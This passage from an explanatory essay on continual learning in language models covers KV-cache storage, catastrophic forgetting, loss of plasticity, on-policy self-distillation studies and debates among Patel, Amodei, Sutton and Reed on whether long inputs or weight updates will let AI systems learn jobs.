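Patel compares this with what the weights can hold. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and each weight takes 16 bits:

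(70 billion × 16) / 15 trillion = 0.075 bits per token

The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. If the model could accept a million tokens, their cache would take up 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights. Each user also needs a separate cache, while all users share one set of weights.

Patel describes the 35-million-fold ratio as a difference in the information stored per token, which is misleading. The model calculates the cache from the text, so the cache can't hold more information about the text than the text does. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the text holds at most 17 bits per token, or about 230 times the figure for the weights. If most tokens are as predictable as Ord estimates, at about 3 bits each, the ratio is only 40. The rest of the cache holds the same information in a form the model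 can use quickly.

The 0.075 bits is also only an average. Pretraining text is very repetitive, and the weights can keep a rule of grammar while losing nearly every sentence that illustrated it. Patel thinks this kind of compression helps people to generalise, and that someone who remembered every working day word for word would not be better at her job. The comparison still gives a useful estimate of the resources needed to keep everything in the input. Designers have found ways to reduce these requirements, such as compressing the cache or consulting only part of it, and Patel doubts that the design of the network is the main obstacle.

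Patel is more troubled that a model loses what it learned when a session ends. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi quotes an earlier essay in which Patel describes writing with a model. The model's first few paragraphs are bad, and its suggestions improve after he rewrites them, but the next session starts from nothing. Patel compares leaving notes for the next session to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Zvi replies that Patel could supply a collection of his rewritten paragraphs at the start of every session, and that a model with tools can do things no music student can, such as write a program that plays the instrument through a robot. His reply works well for writing style, which examples can convey, but is less convincing for skills that nobody has managed to put into examples or code.

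### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Changes to a model's weights persist, but they can damage what the model already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in the small network from the café example, which has one weight for cafés and one for small amounts.

Suppose the firm's old café bills were all over £10 and the bookkeeper filed them as meals. Training from zero then gives weights of 1 and 0. Later the firm starts filing café bills under £10 as "refreshments", so these should score 0 for "meal". If the programmer trains the network only on the new bills, gradient descent lowers both weights equally until they cancel, at ½ and −½. A large café bill now scores ½, halfway between "meal" and "not a meal", although the firm still files large café bills as meals.

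Weights of 1 and −1 would fit both kinds of bill, and the network would have found them if the programmer had mixed old rows with the new ones. Replaying old data like this is a common remedy, but it takes a lot of computation when the old data is most of the internet and new data arrives every day.

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this by training networks on long series of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. Ordinary training gradually became less effective, until the deep networks learned no better than shallow ones. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Their networks were much smaller than language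 models and began with random weights, so the result doesn't show how soon a large pretrained model would lose plasticity. But it is evidence against the simplest plan for continual learning, which is to keep ordinary training running forever.

The choice of training method also affects how much a model forgets. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a model's token probabilities much less than imitation did. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) suggest that, among the many ways of doing a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does, and that models forget less when they stay close to their starting point.

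They measure closeness by the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. Suppose a model gets a question right 31% of the time, using its own wording in 30% of attempts and the bookkeeper's in 1%. Reinforcement learning rewards both wordings. Ideally, it removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the same proportions, which makes the divergence ln(1/0.31), or 1.17. Imitating the bookkeeper's examples teaches the model to use her wording every time, which makes the divergence ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more than it needed to.

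### On-policy self-distillation

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, and most workplaces can't supply a program that checks each piece of work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, try to get the same protection against forgetting from examples alone. Their method uses one model in two roles:

1. The student receives a request, such as how to file a client dinner, and writes an answer.
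2. The teacher is the same model, but it receives the request together with an expert's worked example. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats with new requests.

The method is "on-policy" because the model trains on answers it wrote itself, and "self-distillation" because it learns from a better-informed version of itself. At the point where the answer names a category, the student might give "travel" a probability of 70% and "entertainment" 30%. The teacher, having seen the example, gives 10% and 90%. Shenfeld and colleagues show that matching the teacher is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token earns

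ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Here "entertainment" gets a score of ln(0.9/0.3) = +1.10 and "travel" gets ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same score, and would need several attempts at the answer to calculate it.

Anything that makes the teacher better informed could replace the worked example. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes versions that use correct answers from SDPO, a version that uses feedback such as error messages. Patel hopes to use the whole record of a long working session, so that the model keeps the lessons without memorising the transcript.

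Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on science questions, software tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, whereas with imitation each skill declined once training moved to the next. The improvement from self-distillation persisted even when the model was allowed up to 128 attempts per problem, so the method did more than make existing abilities reliable.

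They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining, using Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, depended on the new facts without naming them.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token of the articles | 9% | 7% |
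| Imitating answers to questions about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the input | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat the other kinds of training. But the last row supports Amodei, because the untrained model did slightly better than the self-distilled one when it was given the right article. Training also required a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles, so the model needed far more study than a person who reads the news once.

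The method improves with scale, which fits Sutton's argument. On the science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with this method than with imitation, but a 7-billion-weight model did four points better and a 14-billion-weight model seven points better, presumably because larger models learn more from the example. The method used about 2.5 times as much compute as imitation and took four times as long. The student still forgot some of what it had learned before, and it sometimes picked up odd habits from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text" when it had no text.

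Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results from SDPO. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, using either SDPO or GRPO. SDPO was ahead at first, scoring 56.4% in mathematics against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, barely above the initial 32.7%, and its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. An SDPO version whose teacher followed the student more quickly scored almost zero after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO improved more slowly but finished above its starting score in every category.

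Wang and colleagues blame a feedback loop. The student is trained to match the teacher on every token, so if the teacher has a bad habit, the student copies it many times in each answer. The teacher then picks the habit up again when it is updated from the student. In a separate test on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the fast version's score on AIME problems from 34.4% to 55.0%.

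The two studies are compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with imitation, while Wang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, and the teachers received different kinds of help. Self-distillation may well cause less forgetting than imitation and more than GRPO. GRPO looks safer where a checker exists. The hope is that self-distillation will be useful in workplaces without one, but the studies tested only three or four subjects in a row, far less than years of varied work.

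### Learning from customers

A few products already learn from use. Patel's example is Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. All those requests train it on the same task, so it hardly matters that gradient descent needs a lot of data. A programmer who sees 400 suggestions a day supplies about a millionth of the data, far too little to teach the model her own preferences.

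Patel wrote in 2026 that no released model had yet learned different things for different users by updating its weights. Coding products such as Codex and Claude Code instead summarise a long session when it fills the context window. The summary can omit important details, and Patel has seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Zvi suggests writing the reason in a code comment, as a careful programmer would. Leaked code for Claude Code mentioned a "dreaming" feature, but Patel guesses that it will write notes rather than update the weights.

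Patel uses the same word for something more ambitious. A model would build a simulation of a customer's work, practise in it and update its weights. This would use huge amounts of compute, and if it worked, it would be a new way to turn compute into skill. He admits that the idea is speculative, because a business is much harder to simulate than a game.

He thinks that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and transfer what it learned in the weeks rated thumbs up into the shared weights. The forecast *AI 2027* described a cruder method, in which developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on data that includes more and more real work.

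Sharing one set of weights creates problems that employing a person doesn't. A firm may not want its competitors to use a model that has learned from its accounts. Sutton told Patel that copying knowledge between AI systems could save much repeated learning, but that a system could also be corrupted by what its copies learned elsewhere. A customer's thumbs up is weak protection against this, since she may not have noticed a mistake in the work.

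### Whether long inputs are enough

Patel asked Amodei when an AI system would match a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes and those of his audience. Amodei guessed one to three years. He said such a system could study the history of edits, watch earlier interviews, read the audience's reactions and question the staff. He thinks broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, and he regards handling longer inputs as an engineering problem.

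Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company, because it reads the code and learns in minutes what might take a new employee months. Patel answered that programming is unusual, since the code is a written record of most of what a programmer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because it shows that when such a record exists, reading it can replace months of learning.

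How far that extends depends on the size of a job's record. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, someone who works 1,000 hours in six months encounters about 2 million words, only twice what a million-token input can hold. But a video editor learns by watching, and an hour of video takes a million tokens. A thousand hours would take a billion tokens, and at Llama 3's rate the cache would fill 328 terabytes. An editing system would have to select and compress what it saw, which newer designs may do well. Patel also pointed out that models get worse at using very long inputs, though Amodei thinks training on longer inputs may fix this.

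Sutton objects to the whole arrangement because he wants a continual learner that would store such information in its weights. His objection describes a different design and doesn't show that long inputs will fail. The disaster experiment suggests that long inputs work very well for facts. There is much less evidence for skills that improve over months of practice, since nobody has compared a model with six months of experience in its input to one with the same experience in its weights.

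Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes a position between the two. In 2025 comments that Zvi quotes, he argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could also do. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thinks that models at the time failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as confusion. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so a lack of local knowledge may now account for a larger share of their failures.

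In the same exchange, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a system would be able to learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person can. Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028, mainly because he expects AI to speed up the research.

### Practice that only the world can provide

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a better learner would still be held back by a lack of things to learn from. His target is the idea that automated AI researchers, working inside a data centre, could quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. His argument runs as follows:

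1. Most skills come only from practising them.
2. For most skills, AI companies have nothing their models could practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency can't help where the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulation can't create it, because it depends on how real people will behave.
5. So models will have to get it by working in the economy.

Reed points out that for most tasks the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares training on text about other tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. He says Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

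The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated laboratory could improve its models only against its own tests. Reed reports that when automatic graders accepted solutions in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, the maintainers of the software projects would have rejected almost half of them. A system working on elections or sales would not have even that reliable a measure to aim at.

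The fourth step is the most original. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that a market produces information nobody had beforehand. Until a firm offers a new product at some price, there may be no record of how many people will buy it. No amount of compute can recover a record that doesn't exist, though a good simulation can narrow the range of likely answers.

The first step of the argument overstates how separate skills are. Training on mathematics improved programming, and the best models learned to play many of the ARC-AGI-3 games without practising those particular games. Reed acknowledges that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, but says that if it did, companies would have done more to demonstrate it.

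He also considers the reply that automated researchers could invent an excellent continual learner, which would then learn everything else almost as soon as it was deployed. He doubts that they could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. His doubt seems only partly justified. Researchers can test a learner on unfamiliar games, new programming languages or historical records withheld from its training. Such tests would probably identify large improvements, even if they missed weaknesses that appear only when the learner deals with people.

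Reed's third step also proves less than he needs. No learner, however efficient, can learn a task without data about it, but that doesn't mean it needs a long apprenticeship. A person can become a competent negotiator after a few dozen negotiations, and a system that learned as quickly and shared what it learned among thousands of copies might need only days of real work. Where each attempt takes months, as with an election or a new drug, the copies could run many attempts at once but would still have to wait for the results.
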